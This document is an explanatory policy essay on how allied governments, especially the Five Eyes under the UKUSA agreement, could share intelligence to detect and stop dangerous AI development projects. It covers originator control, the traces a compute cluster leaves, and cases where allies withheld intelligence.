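# Sharing intelligence among allies to stop dangerous AI projects

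## What it means to share intelligence on AI projects

Intelligence sharing means that one government's agencies tell another government what they have learned about a third party. Allied states have relied on it for decades against rival powers, terrorist groups and the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Some researchers now propose applying it to artificial intelligence. A government might judge an AI project dangerous, for example, because its developers could lose control of the system or because a hostile state meant to use it for attacks. That government would want to know where the project was, how advanced it was and who could stop it, and its allies might have some of this information.

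No arrangement for pooling intelligence on AI projects is publicly known yet. Governments do have older arrangements covering weapons and the goods used to make them. Whether those could also work for AI projects depends on some distinctions that officials sometimes confuse.

### Counterproliferation

*Counterproliferation in U.S. Policy* (2025), a Congressional Research Service report, defines the older term "counterproliferation" as whatever a government does, through its diplomats, soldiers, police, spies or financial authorities, to stop others from getting or using weapons of mass destruction, or to deal with the consequences if they succeed. The Pentagon has used the word since the 1990s. The tools range from detecting a suspicious purchase to bombing a factory, and a recent example is the US strikes on three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Nonproliferation, according to the report,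 works through treaties, international organisations, sanctions and export-control arrangements.

The line between nonproliferation and counterproliferation is not sharp. In *Nonproliferation with Attitude*, a 2018 speech, US Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Ford conceded that no official definition existed and offered his own. He described nonproliferation as putting up barriers to dangerous technology in general, and counterproliferation as its more proactive part, which targets particular transfers and the brokers, shippers and financiers who arrange them. Ford counts sanctions as a counterproliferation tool, while the Congressional Research Service classes them as nonproliferation. His distinction carries over to AI fairly well. AI counterproliferation is action by states to find, delay or stop AI projects they judge dangerous, or to keep those projects from getting the chips,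 models and know-how they need.

Export licensing is easy to confuse with counterproliferation because both deal with particular transfers. An exporter starts the licensing process by declaring a sale, but smugglers don't declare theirs, so governments have to find them. Suppose a company wants 2,000 advanced chips for a project that several governments fear. A treaty limiting such projects would be nonproliferation. If the seller applied for permission and an official refused, that would be licensing. If the company then bought the chips through a front firm abroad, and an intelligence service noticed and got a port to hold the shipment, that would be counterproliferation.

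Licensing offices often need information that intelligence services have. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, proposed placing intelligence specialists beside the legal and technical staff of the US export-control bureau, so that officials could prevent violations instead of punishing them afterwards. Some of this coordination has long existed for weapons. Ford described four working groups, which the State Department has chaired since the 1990s, that review information on suspect transfers and act on it. The groups he listed cover nuclear technology, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and conventional arms, but not AI.

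### Forms of shared intelligence

What one state gives another varies a good deal, and the form largely settles what the recipient can do with it.

Raw intelligence is the original material, such as a photograph, an intercepted message or an informant's words. *Improving U.S. Intelligence Sharing with Allies and Partners* (Byman, 2025) draws on more than 35 interviews with current and former officials and other experts. One interviewee said that raw material lets agencies "check each other's homework". It also lets them do analysis that the sender has not done. Ford described photographs from December 2017, which reached Washington through its partners, of a ship called the *Jin Hye* transferring cargo to another vessel in the East China Sea. The second ship carried a false name and false registration numbers, but American analysts identified it as North Korean, and a United Nations committee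 then listed both ships. A one-line summary of the photographs would have given the analysts much less to work with.

A finished assessment gives the analysts' conclusion, usually drawn from several sources. A minister can read it in five minutes, but it passes on any mistakes the analysts made. South Korea has limited satellite imagery and signals interception of its own, so its officials find it hard to challenge American conclusions that depend on either. According to Byman, some South Koreans claim that Washington knowingly gave them false information about a North Korean sale of nuclear material to Libya. Whether or not the claim is true, the suspicion is hard to dispel when one side holds all the evidence.

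To sanitise a report, the sender removes whatever would reveal the source or method. American officials call the result a tearline. It might state that a firm has bought 12,000 AI chips through intermediaries, but leave out the engineer who said so and the meeting where he said it. Byman notes that the ally gets only a partial picture and that the text is often slow to produce.

A country can also send an ally a bare tip, such as a request to hold a container until Thursday, without giving a reason. This exposes the source least but requires the most trust from the ally. If the ally's customs service opens the container and finds only washing machines, it can't tell whether the tip was wrong or came too late. In many countries, an official would also need a stated ground for the search.

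The number of countries sharing intelligence also matters. Byman found that agencies usually prefer to deal with one partner at a time, because each additional reader makes a leak more likely, and that larger groups often exchange reports too broad to be of much use. This is a problem for AI because the chips, money and staff of one project may pass through half a dozen countries, and a warning sent to all of them will probably lack detail.

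### Originator control

Most sharing takes place under originator control, also called the third-party rule, which bars a recipient from passing intelligence on without the consent of the agency that supplied it. If an agency in state A gives intelligence to state B, for example, B needs that agency's consent before passing it to state C, even if all three states are friendly.

1. An engineer tells A's intelligence service that a firm is filling a disused aluminium smelter with AI chips. A reports this to B, with a marking that forbids B to pass it on.
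2. B's analysts compare the firm's name with freight records and see that the next consignment will go through a port in C. Only C can stop it, and B may not yet tell C.
3. B writes to A's service, names C as the intended recipient, proposes a wording and explains the urgency.
4. The officers who know the engineer consider how many people could have told this story, how well C keeps secrets, and whether C might act so visibly that the firm starts looking for the leak.
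5. A consents, refuses or supplies a sanitised wording. If C receives the warning, C takes on the same duty, so a request to bring in a fourth state goes back to A.

The published texts on the rule mostly concern agencies inside the US government, but they explain its logic. The CIA's *Use of Dissemination and Extraction of Information Controlled by Originator (ORCON) Marking*, a memorandum on a directive of October 1975, reserves the marking for cases of "unique source sensitivity factors, known to the originator". Only the originator knows how few people had access to a fact, so only the originator can tell what disclosing it would reveal. Officials have since loosened the rule within the US government. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Sharing other-agency classified information*, one US agency may generally pass newer classified documents to another without the originator's permission,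 unless the originator has marked them as requiring it. Even for marked material, *ICPG 710.1*, guidance from ODNI, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, allows lists of recipients whom the originator has approved in advance. Allies could in principle agree on a similar list for AI warnings, though nothing public suggests that they have.

Agencies accept the rule because without it they would share less. An informant may die if his name gets out, and a satellite or listening system worth billions may lose its value if it is exposed. Smaller services also worry, as one officer told Byman, that if they reveal a source to the Americans, the Americans may recruit him for themselves by offering more money. People don't always keep the rule. President Trump angered the Israelis by disclosing their information about Syria.

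Getting approval to share intelligence takes time. US guidance calls for an answer to a sharing request within seven working days, but one American official told Byman that the process "can be a day, it can be a month". The more agencies contributed to a report, the more of them must agree to its release. Refusing is the safer choice for officers, who risk punishment if they share wrongly but little if they refuse. One foreign official recalled that the Americans had later labeled information from his own service as not releasable to foreigners. When two countries have no sharing agreement with each other, their intelligence has to go through a third. Japan and South Korea sent each other intelligence only through Washington until they signed an agreement in 2016.

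### The clues an AI project leaves

A large AI project needs specialised chips, a building to house them, a lot of electricity, skilled people and money. All of these leave traces outside the project. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews the clues that a state could pick up without the suspected state's permission, and the ways of hiding them. The table draws largely on that list. Its third column, on who is likely to hold each clue, is inferred from who keeps which records.

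| Clue | What others may notice | States likely to hold it | How a sponsor may hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | Sales records, customs entries, orders for servers and cooling gear | Those that make, sell or tranship the hardware | Older or home-made chips |
| Power use | Substations, transmission lines, waste heat, load on the grid | The host state; states with good imaging satellites | A site inside a power plant; cooling into a large body of water |
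| Staff | Researchers, builders and technicians who move, talk or object | Neighbours; states where the staff trained or have worked | A small team under strict secrecy |
| Messages | Traffic among developers, suppliers and the site | The few states with large signals agencies | Tight discipline over communications |
| Money | Large payments for specialised hardware | States whose banks handle the payments | Shell companies |

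A single clue is rarely conclusive. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that some methods of spotting underground construction may not distinguish a data centre from any other buried structure. An aluminium smelter draws as much power as a large data centre, and chip invoices may lead to an ordinary cloud company. There is stronger reason for suspicion when the invoices and the power lines lead to the same building. Data centres also have to buy more than chips, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out, so the suppliers of other specialised components may hold records that the chip makers lack.

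Different governments hold these records, which is the basic case for sharing them. Byman describes such an exchange over North Korea, in which the United States supplies signals intelligence and South Korea supplies human sources. Small states can contribute more than their budgets suggest, since they often have good sources in their own region and some run the ports and banks that the hardware and payments pass through. The host state usually has the best information, including its own grid data, company registers and police, but if it is also the project's sponsor, nobody else will see its records.

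### Why size matters

Most of these traces are smaller for smaller projects. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the power draw of 100,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely sold AI chip, at about 130 megawatts. At the same ratio, 10,000 chips would draw about 13 megawatts and 1,000 chips about 1.3. The paper also cites a 2023 estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide have more than 10 megawatts of capacity. Analysts could therefore find a 10,000-chip site by checking data centres of that size one by one, but a 1,000-chip site would not stand out by its power use.

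In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) include notes to a draft treaty that estimate how easily sites of different sizes could be detected. They consider sites with 100,000 chips easy to find and sites with 10,000 likely to be relatively easy. They are unclear about sites with 1,000 chips, and expect that detection may become quite difficult below 100. These are the judgements of researchers who favour such a treaty, and they report no trial in which some people hid chips and others looked for them. They think intelligence services could probably find sites down to about 10,000 chips themselves, but for smaller sites they rely on domestic authorities with powers to demand sales records and question technicians. A government hiding its own project would not provide that help, so the 1,000-chip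 estimate looks optimistic in that case.

The later *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) is more guarded, even about large sites. It argues that nobody can fully rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger one would be hard to hide. Of 20.2 million chips produced, 15.7 million can be traced to the company that owns them, and further tracing would probably still leave about a million unaccounted for. That million is a loose upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, because the missing chips are very unlikely to all be in one place, but it would be enough for a hundred sites of 10,000 chips each.

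The size of a site also determines how long a warning stays useful. Training runs are usually measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations by a computer. Wasil and colleagues cite a figure of roughly 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for the most powerful systems of 2024. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip performance, 10,000 H100s could do that much in about twelve days, while 1,000 would need nearly four months. So a larger site, though easier to find, may finish its run while B is still waiting for A's consent. A smaller one leaves more time for consultation but may escape notice. Allies would therefore do better to share what they know while the sponsor is still buying chips and building the site.

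The thresholds also change over time. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that trend continued, work that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in two years and about 120 in four, which is close to the range where they expect detection to become hard.

A more radical possibility is that AI could be built without the enormous amounts of computation that present methods need. The human brain learns a wide range of skills on very little power, so some suspect that a more brain-like algorithm could make general AI, meaning a system with roughly the full breadth of human ability, trainable on modest hardware. Scher and colleagues do not argue for this version, but they think that methods other than today's deep learning would probably need far less computation, and they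 admit that their treaty would not withstand the success of one. The hypothesis is disputed. Nobody has demonstrated such an algorithm, and recent advances have come from better algorithms running on ever larger clusters. The brain is evidence that efficient learning is possible, but it gives little indication of when engineers will reproduce it or what chips they will need. If they did reproduce it, allied services would learn almost nothing from customs records and power lines. They would have to monitor people and messages, and hope that the group of researchers able to do the work stayed small enough to watch. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people can do today's frontier research.

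### Three questions for every case

Who shares? The state with the decisive clue may be a close ally, a port city with divided loyalties or a rival.

Allies that share intelligence may withhold the source's name, the raw intelligence or the reason for the request, which affects whether the recipient can check the claim before acting on it.

In the smelter example, the person who can act on the warning and stop the consignment is a customs officer in C. That officer has probably never seen an intelligence report, and needs a lawful reason to open the crate.

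## The Five Eyes agreement and its members' statements on AI

The Five Eyes are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Since the early years of the Cold War, their agencies have pooled signals intelligence, which comes from intercepting messages and other electronic emissions. In the smelter example, state B had to write to state A and wait for an answer. Five Eyes agencies share a lot without being asked, so they could probably alert each other to a hidden AI project faster than most allies could. How much they would share depends on where the project is and who runs it.

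### What the agreement requires

British and American officials signed the founding document, now called the UKUSA agreement, on 5 March 1946. They promised to tell no third party that it existed, and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, did not officially acknowledge it until 2006, according to Newsday's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published*. GCHQ and the US National Security Agency (NSA) released the early papers in 2010. NSA's press release, *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010), described the agreement as still the foundation of the two agencies' cooperation.

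The current version of the Five Eyes agreement is secret. Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018) describes the documents that the campaign group and a Yale law clinic obtained by suing American agencies. The current text was not among them, so outsiders have to reconstruct the arrangement from papers that are sixty to eighty years old.

The main clauses appear in ANCIB's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Agreement* (1945), a draft that negotiators approved on 1 November 1945, four months before the signing. The Army-Navy Communication Intelligence Board (ANCIB) represented the American side, and the London Signal Intelligence Board (LSIB) the British. A redraft of October 1956 is in the same file as LSIB's *Amendment No. 4 to the Appendices to the UKUSA Agreement* (1955). The officials who prepared the redraft wrote that they had changed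 as little as practicable, and the rules on exchange, third parties and commercial use are nearly the same in both texts.

The agreement covers communications intelligence. Each party gives the other the results of six kinds of work on foreign communications: collecting messages, acquiring documents and equipment, analysing traffic patterns, breaking codes, decrypting and translating, and learning how foreign networks are organised. A party may withhold any of these results only if the other agrees. It may withhold methods and techniques without the other's consent when its "special interests so require", but it must notify the other and describe what it is withholding in enough detail, in its own opinion, to convey the significance. Both parties promised to keep such exceptions to a minimum.

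These terms reverse the incentives that Byman found in ordinary sharing, where an officer who refuses a request risks little. Under UKUSA, an officer who wants to keep an intercept from the ally has to raise the matter with the ally first.

The rule on outsiders is stricter than ordinary originator control. Neither side may deal with a third party on communications intelligence without the other's agreement, and a third party may receive the product only if both boards approve. Suppose A and B in the smelter example belonged to the Five Eyes and C did not. If A had learned of the shipment from its own intercept, it would still need B's agreement to warn C.

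A separate clause requires each board to ensure that no information derived from intercepts reaches anyone who "will exploit it for commercial purposes", unless the board has notified the other side and obtained consent for that particular case. The clause applies to government bodies as well as companies. It doesn't prohibit collecting economic information, and the 1945 draft expressly includes foreign messages of economic value among the communications to be shared.

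### How the agencies divide the work

Appendices to the agreement set out how the parties work together day to day. *Tabular Comparison of Appendices to U.S.-British Comint Agreement* shows the 1946 and 1948 versions side by side. In both versions, each party gives the other raw intercepts, finished intelligence and technical material "continuously, currently, and without request", along with information about its own priorities and facilities. Each party keeps liaison staff at the other's centre, and both use standard terminology, layout and procedures so that their analysts can use each other's work.

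In 1946 the two sides also promised "all possible division of labour" and a gradual integration of their efforts. By 1948 they were more cautious and settled for allocating tasks informally. According to that year's appendices, neither side could accept fixed commitments, because each agency had to serve its own government's needs and might have to move people to other targets. An agency that accepted a task would send its partner the results, by radio if the partner wished. If it had to drop the task, it would tell the partner as soon as possible. An agency that handed over a task would try to keep intercepting wherever it had been getting material that nobody else could get.

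Some of this cooperation takes place at shared sites such as Pine Gap, a base near Alice Springs that Australia and the United States run jointly. According to Privacy International, the Americans control satellites from the base that can monitor wireless communications across several continents.

Under the 1948 compromise, the agencies automatically share whatever they have collected, but none of them is obliged to look for AI projects. An agency will watch foreign laboratories if its own government asks it to, or if it informally accepts the task. If all five governments regard hidden AI projects as someone else's priority, the agencies will have little intelligence about them to share.

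The volume of shared intelligence is another difficulty. The 1946 appendices allowed the parties to revise the exchange if it occupied too many of their staff. An intercept in which a contractor orders cooling pumps for a disused smelter could reach all five agencies within hours, but their analysts might not read it or see why it mattered. It would serve as a warning only if someone connected the pumps with the chips.

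The old papers also deal with the risk of acting on an intercept. The 1948 appendices acknowledge that in wartime the full value of communications intelligence depends on using it in operations. The 1956 papers let commanders send certain lower-grade intelligence uncoded in urgent cases, preferably as an order worded so that nobody could trace it to an intercept. The civilian equivalent would be an instruction to search a particular crate, with some other reason given for the search. This would protect the source, but a court might later ask for the real reason.

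### From two members to five

The 1945 draft describes Britain's self-governing Dominions as neither parties to the agreement nor third parties. Britain would keep the United States informed of its arrangements with them. The United States would deal with Australia and New Zealand only through Britain or with British approval, but it could make its own arrangements with Canada after hearing Britain's views.

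Minutes of USCIB, the American board that later took over ANCIB's role, record a January 1947 conversation in which a Canadian delegate, Mr Crean, said he had no particular objection to an agreement with the United States but didn't quite see the need for one. According to the NSA, UKUSA was extended to Canada in 1948 and to Australia and New Zealand in 1956.

NSA's *UKUSA Agreement Release*, which lists the declassified papers, calls these countries "Second Parties", a term that distinguishes them from third parties outside the group. The 1956 redraft required participating Commonwealth agencies to follow the same rules on outsiders, security and commercial use. Second Party status does not guarantee a full share of the intelligence, and the United States reduced what it gave New Zealand in 1985.

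### What the five governments have said about AI

The five countries' ministers responsible for home affairs and security have issued joint statements on AI, and so have the heads of their cyber security agencies. The ministers don't run the signals exchange, and their communiqués also cover subjects such as migration, child protection and fraud. A promise to "share information" in one of these communiqués may therefore have nothing to do with UKUSA.

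The Five Country Ministerial communiqué (2024) treats AI mainly as a tool for malicious people, listing disinformation, malware, terrorist content, deepfake pornography and child sexual abuse material. The ministers said that their governments continued to share information about how they were setting up frameworks to manage AI risks, that is, about regulation.

A passage on research is closer to counterproliferation. In it, the ministers pledged to share "threat information on research security", including how foreign organisations may be getting round safeguards. This could cover an attempt to steal AI know-how from a university. It would be less useful for finding a foreign laboratory that had developed its own methods or had already obtained what it wanted.

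The heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies issued a more urgent statement on 22 June 2026. They expected advanced AI models to exceed what industry anticipated and to transform both attack and defence in cyberspace (Five Eyes cyber security agencies, 2026). "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They addressed business leaders, and most of their advice was familiar: install security updates faster, replace unsupported systems, limit access and rehearse for a breach. The only sharing they mentioned was of cyber threat information, which they called critical to collective security.

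The leaders of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies issued this statement, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* reported. Other press reports attributed it to others. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* credited the Five Eyes Intelligence Oversight and Review Council, a forum for the bodies that review intelligence agencies' conduct. The Decoder's *Five Eyes intelligence alliance says frontier AI models could reshape offensive cyber* named the five signals intelligence agencies.

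The signatories of the copy that the Five Eyes cyber security agencies published in Australia show how the confusion could arise. Five of the six lead cyber security bodies inside signals agencies: the Australian Signals Directorate, Canada's Communications Security Establishment, New Zealand's Government Communications Security Bureau, GCHQ and the NSA. The sixth, Nick Andersen, was acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a civilian US agency. The organisations that run the signals exchange were therefore closely involved, but their defensive branches signed the text, to get companies to protect themselves.

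Reporters also disagreed about what would happen within months. The agencies forecast a change in cyber capabilities, but they did not predict who would have access to which models or identify any project that worried them. CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* reported that the agencies expected the public to have broad access within the year to hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Fable 5, which the agencies did not write.

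The ministers met again in Sydney on 25 and 26 August 2026. Britain published their communiqué two days later, on a page that lists AI and national security among five priorities (UK government, *Five Country Ministerial Communiqué 2026*, 2026). According to the communiqué (Five Country Ministerial, 2026), ministers discussed the characteristics of an AI model that "may require additional government scrutiny". They also shared lessons from national tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through an imagined emergency.

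In the Sydney text, ministers did not publish a list of characteristics or a threshold, announce that they had agreed on either, or promise that a government finding such a model would tell the other four. A common list would help, since an intercept about a large training run may alarm analysts in one country and seem unimportant to those in another. But the ministers were discussing models, and an intelligence service watching from outside is more likely to see a building, a power line and chip invoices than the abilities of a model whose training is unfinished.

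The communiqué is firmer on other subjects than on AI. The five governments promise to work more closely on intelligence and on assessing and disrupting threats ahead of major events such as the Olympics. On online fraud, they are sharing information and focusing on the most harmful scam centres. Those passages identify a target and commit the governments to joint work against it, while the AI passage records discussions, shared lessons and a commitment to work with industry.

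None of the three texts contains a public commitment to pool intelligence on AI projects. This is only weak evidence that no secret commitment exists, since GCHQ went a long time without acknowledging UKUSA at all. The members may not need a new commitment to share signals intelligence, because the exchange clauses cover foreign communications on any subject. If GCHQ intercepted a foreign ministry's plans for a secret AI laboratory, the 1956 terms would already require it to pass them to the NSA, unless the two agencies had agreed on an exception. The published statements do not indicate that the members have made such laboratories a joint target or decided what to do when they find one.

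### Foreign state laboratories

The agreement works fairly well for monitoring a laboratory run by a hostile government, because it was written to cover that kind of government's messages. The members do not have to argue over whether the project counts as foreign, and they have shared intelligence on rival states for decades. All five can receive the raw intercepts, so one agency's analysts can challenge another's translation or conclusion. South Korean officials found this hard to do when they depended on American collection.

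Even here, the automatic exchange covers only some of the clues an AI project leaves. The engineer who told A about the smelter was a human source, and UKUSA would not have required A to share his story. Bank records, customs entries and satellite photographs also fall outside the six kinds of work. Both texts provide for some exchange of supporting material from other sources, but only where it serves a technical purpose and does not harm national interests. The five governments may share these other clues under other agreements, but those involve delays.

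A sponsor who knows about the Five Eyes will also be careful with messages. A small team in one building can discuss most of its work in person, but it still has to buy hardware and pay people, which may produce messages abroad that an agency can intercept. Intelligence sharing would matter more if efficient algorithms ever made large data centres unnecessary, though analysts would struggle to tell important conversations from ordinary scientific talk.

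The five members also depend on non-member countries to act. Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced AI chips, is not a member, and neither are Singapore and Malaysia, which lie on important trade routes. Australia can quickly share a warning with Britain, but a port authority in Southeast Asia may have to wait while officials decide whether it can see the warning.

### Private firms and commercial rivals

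Members can intercept the communications of a private laboratory in a non-member country. The 1956 redraft of the agreement defines foreign communications to include government messages and any messages of foreign nationals that may contain valuable information, although a few words of the definition remain redacted. It is harder to use the resulting intelligence without giving the laboratory's competitors an advantage.

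Suppose GCHQ intercepts messages in which a foreign company describes a much cheaper way to train large models. Intelligence analysts may be unable to tell whether the method works, let alone whether it is dangerous. Many of the people who could judge it work for rival companies, some of which are American. Showing them the messages might settle the question, but it would also reveal the method to the company's rivals.

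The commercial clause requires Britain and the United States to agree on any disclosure to someone who would exploit the information for profit. Under a 1961 security agreement between the two governments, which Privacy International obtained, a government that receives classified information from the other may also use it only for the purpose for which it was supplied, and must respect patents, copyrights and trade secrets.

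The 1961 papers do allow governments to give classified material to cleared contractors, and under some conditions the United States may send it directly to a British-owned firm on American soil. A small group of cleared engineers could therefore examine an intercept under a duty not to use it in their ordinary jobs. They might not be able to keep that duty, since they can't forget a good idea once they have seen it. Governments that employ their own AI specialists can avoid some of this difficulty.

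Suspicion may do as much harm as an actual leak. If the United States asked Australia to help close a foreign laboratory, and American companies then took over its customers, Australian officials might wonder whether the warning had been meant to help those companies. They would be more likely to trust the next warning if they had seen the raw intercepts and could judge the danger themselves.

A laboratory in a friendly country outside the group, such as France or Japan, adds a diplomatic problem. It is foreign under the agreement, so the members may collect and exchange its messages, but only the host government can lawfully search the building. To ask for a search, the members would have to agree to approach that government and then decide how much to reveal. Even a sanitised report might show that they had intercepted the company's messages, and the government might well be angrier about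 that than worried about the laboratory.

### Projects inside a member state

The 1956 redraft excludes the United States and the Commonwealth from its definition of a foreign country. Its exchange clauses therefore don't cover messages between the managers of a Californian, British or Canadian AI company, although a foreign government's messages about such a company could still be shared. The drafters left the British to define the Commonwealth. Today's Commonwealth includes India, Singapore and Malaysia, so it matters a good deal which countries the agreement now treats as foreign, but that is not public.

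At a joint meeting in October 1945, before the draft was finished, negotiators considered reserving tasks that either side regarded as purely "domestic", provided that both agreed to each exception. The two sides had just fought a war against common enemies, and they were not planning for a case in which one of them regarded a company in the other's territory as a danger to the world. That could now happen with AI, because several of the most advanced developers are American.

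The main clauses of the 1945 draft and 1956 redraft of the Five Eyes agreement don't include a promise not to spy on one another, though people often describe the agreement that way. They only leave the partners' own communications out of the exchange. Later papers may contain a pledge, or the members may observe one by custom, but the public record doesn't settle how closely they follow any such pledge. In any case, a government that suspected a dangerous AI project in a partner's territory would have to weigh what it might learn by spying against the damage if the partner found out.

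If British officials feared that an American laboratory was about to lose control of an AI system, they would need the US government's cooperation from the start. Under the 1956 terms, the London board could make arrangements on communications intelligence with an American authority only through the American board or with its approval. If the US government shared the concern, it could use its own legal powers to question the company and examine its records, and would have little need for British intercepts. If it was sponsoring the project, it would be unlikely to help Britain investigate.

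An ally could be more useful when a company is hiding a project from its own government. For example, a Canadian firm might buy chips through an Australian subsidiary and pay for them from a London bank. Australian and British officials could notice parts of this before the Canadian government did. They would probably do better to share the information through customs, police or financial channels, because UKUSA's automatic exchange does not cover business records and Canadian prosecutors might need evidence they could present in court.

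Domestic surveillance law is another obstacle. Democracies usually limit spying on their own residents more tightly than spying on foreigners, and a government could evade those limits by accepting from an ally what it may not collect itself. According to Open Rights Group's *Intelligence sharing between the UK and the USA*, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee thought British agencies received so much intercepted material from foreign partners that the draft Investigatory Powers Bill should cover it, and wanted the bill to set out the powers and limits more explicitly. The campaign group, which favours tighter controls, wrote that the government had not acted on the recommendation and that oversight bodies had never completed a full review of raw intelligence sharing.

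Secrecy makes such reviews harder. Privacy International notes that governments have applied the third-party rule to their own oversight bodies, so a watchdog may need a foreign agency's consent to see what that agency supplied. If a government closed a company's data centre based on an ally's intercept, the company would want someone independent to check the intercept, but the watchdog best placed to do so might not be allowed to read it.

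A mistaken warning can also do serious harm to a person. Privacy International cites the case of Maher Arar. The Canadian government produced inaccurate intelligence about him, which later reached the United States. American officials detained him for 12 days and then sent him to Syria, where he was tortured. An AI researcher who had changed jobs, moved to another country and bought unusual hardware could also look suspicious to an analyst, even if all three had innocent explanations.

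Governments can learn about some domestic projects without intercepting anything. The Five Country Ministerial in Sydney committed its members to work with industry on "timely access to frontier models". The stated aims were secure innovation and stronger cyber security, but officials who use a model early can also learn what it can do. This requires the company's cooperation, and a company hiding a project would not offer access to it.

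## When partners cut back sharing, in 1985 and 2025

Even Five Eyes governments can reduce intelligence sharing with one another when they disagree, as the United States did with New Zealand in 1985. In 2025 the Netherlands, and reportedly Britain, withheld some intelligence from the United States. The three governments had different reasons, any of which could also lead an ally to withhold a warning about a hidden AI project.

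### New Zealand and the USS Buchanan

David Lange's newly elected government barred nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships from New Zealand's ports. The US Navy never says whether a particular ship carries nuclear weapons, so the ban effectively kept out its whole fleet, as the Wilson Center's *New Zealand's Anti-Nuclear Legislation and the United States in 1985* explains. Washington then proposed a visit by the destroyer USS *Buchanan*. According to NZHistory's *USS Buchanan refused entry to New Zealand*, the Americans thought it might attract little political attention, while Lange had hoped for a ship whose nuclear status was less ambiguous. His government refused the visit on 4 February 1985. Within days Washington had cut its "visible intelligence and military ties" with New Zealand.

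Accounts differ on how much intelligence sharing stopped. The Wilson Center describes the end of all intelligence sharing, and a newspaper report of 18 December 1985 in the Papers Past archive also refers to a halt. The Heritage Foundation's *Dealing with Wayward New Zealand*, a think-tank paper from the period, mentions only agreements on military intelligence. In Time's *A Rise in the Temperature*, Lange says an official in Washington told him of cuts that included "some intelligence sharing", joint exercises and officer training. The narrower versions are more plausible, because New Zealand stayed in the Five Eyes. Part of the signals exchange probably continued secretly, though none of these accounts identifies which part.

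The Americans were punishing New Zealand for a policy, and none of these accounts has them complaining that it had leaked or misused anything. In the December newspaper report, a Defence Department official said that Washington didn't need New Zealand's four frigates or its ports, but wanted "to remind allies that a treaty is a treaty". The punishment didn't change the policy. On 10 December 1985, Lange introduced a bill to write the ban into law. ADST, an archive of American diplomats' recollections, records that the United States suspended its treaty obligations to New Zealand in September 1986, calling it "a friend, but not an ally".

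Punishing an ally this way can also hurt the country that does it. Lange said the cuts threatened New Zealand's ability to watch the South Pacific. According to a historian Byman cites, New Zealand covers that region and Southeast Asia for all of the Five Eyes.

An American administration might stop sending AI warnings to an ally because of a dispute over tariffs or the regulation of American technology companies. If that ally were state C in the smelter example, the chips would pass through its port unnoticed, and the resulting AI system could endanger the United States as much as it endangered C. That is a good reason to keep AI warnings out of such disputes, but a government looking for leverage will be tempted to withhold whatever the other side needs most.

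### The Dutch services become more selective

In October 2025 the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services gave a joint interview to the newspaper *de Volkskrant*. Peter Reesink of the MIVD, the military service, confirmed that the services sometimes no longer told the Americans things. Erik Akerboom of the AIVD, the civilian service, said that they now decided case by case what to share, and that they were alert to human rights violations and to the politicisation of intelligence, which usually means bending findings to suit political leaders. According to DutchNews' *Dutch intelligence services now share less information with US* (2025), Akerboom would not specify what they withheld, and neither man could rule out that raw data about Dutch citizens was still reaching the United States.

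They worried about what the recipient would do with the material, and other Dutch intelligence veterans had doubted whether Washington could keep it safe. Earlier that year, senior American officials had discussed military strikes in a group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app, and accidentally invited a journalist. Rob Bertholee, a former head of the AIVD, argued in DutchNews' *Security services still sharing data with US despite concerns* (2025) that exchanges should happen only under strict conditions.

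Close allies have had such doubts before. Byman recounts that during the Second World War, Britain and the United States thought Australian security so lax that they kept signals intelligence from much of Australia's cabinet. During the partition of Palestine, Britain did not circulate its intelligence committee's papers on the subject because it thought the United States too sympathetic to one side.

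The Dutch government gave a milder account than the heads of its intelligence services. On 17 December 2025 the interior minister, Mr Rijkaart, told a parliamentary committee that the intelligence relationship with the United States was unchanged, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2026), the record of the debate. One member called this remarkable, since the services had already said that they were holding back. Rijkaart replied that the services weighed every case. Another member had asked whether the Americans were also sharing less, and Rijkaart had said that he didn't know and that she would have to ask them. Both the minister's account and the service heads' may be true, because two services can stay on good terms while one sends fewer reports, but the heads are the better witnesses to what their services did.

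He also listed some of the criteria that Dutch law sets for judging a foreign service:

- how firmly it is embedded in a democratic system
- whether its country respects human rights
- how professional and reliable it is
- what its own law empowers it to do
- how well it protects data

The law currently requires such an assessment only for cooperation with one partner at a time. In June, the defence minister, Yeşilgöz-Zegerius (2026), told parliament in *Beantwoording Schriftelijk Overleg over de Militaire Inlichtingen- en Veiligheidsdienst* that a planned law would extend the requirement to cooperation in groups. A pool of states exchanging AI warnings would be such a group. Jennifer Sims, a scholar quoted by Byman, argues that the least trusted member generally determines the quality of what a group exchanges. If the Dutch distrusted one participant, they might join but contribute only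 vague reports. That would be a loss, because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a sponsor trying to produce such chips at home would need similar machines.

Politicisation could also suppress inconvenient reports about AI projects. Suppose a Dutch informant reports that a suspected foreign laboratory is using its chips to forecast the weather. If the US president has already called the laboratory a threat, Dutch officials may doubt that anyone in Washington will pass the report on. They would have some grounds for doubt. *Transatlantic Intelligence Sharing Is Under Pressure*, a July 2026 opinion piece in The Contrarian, describes how the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, dismissed two senior analysts after their council's assessment contradicted the administration's legal case for deporting Venezuelans.

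### Britain and the drug boats

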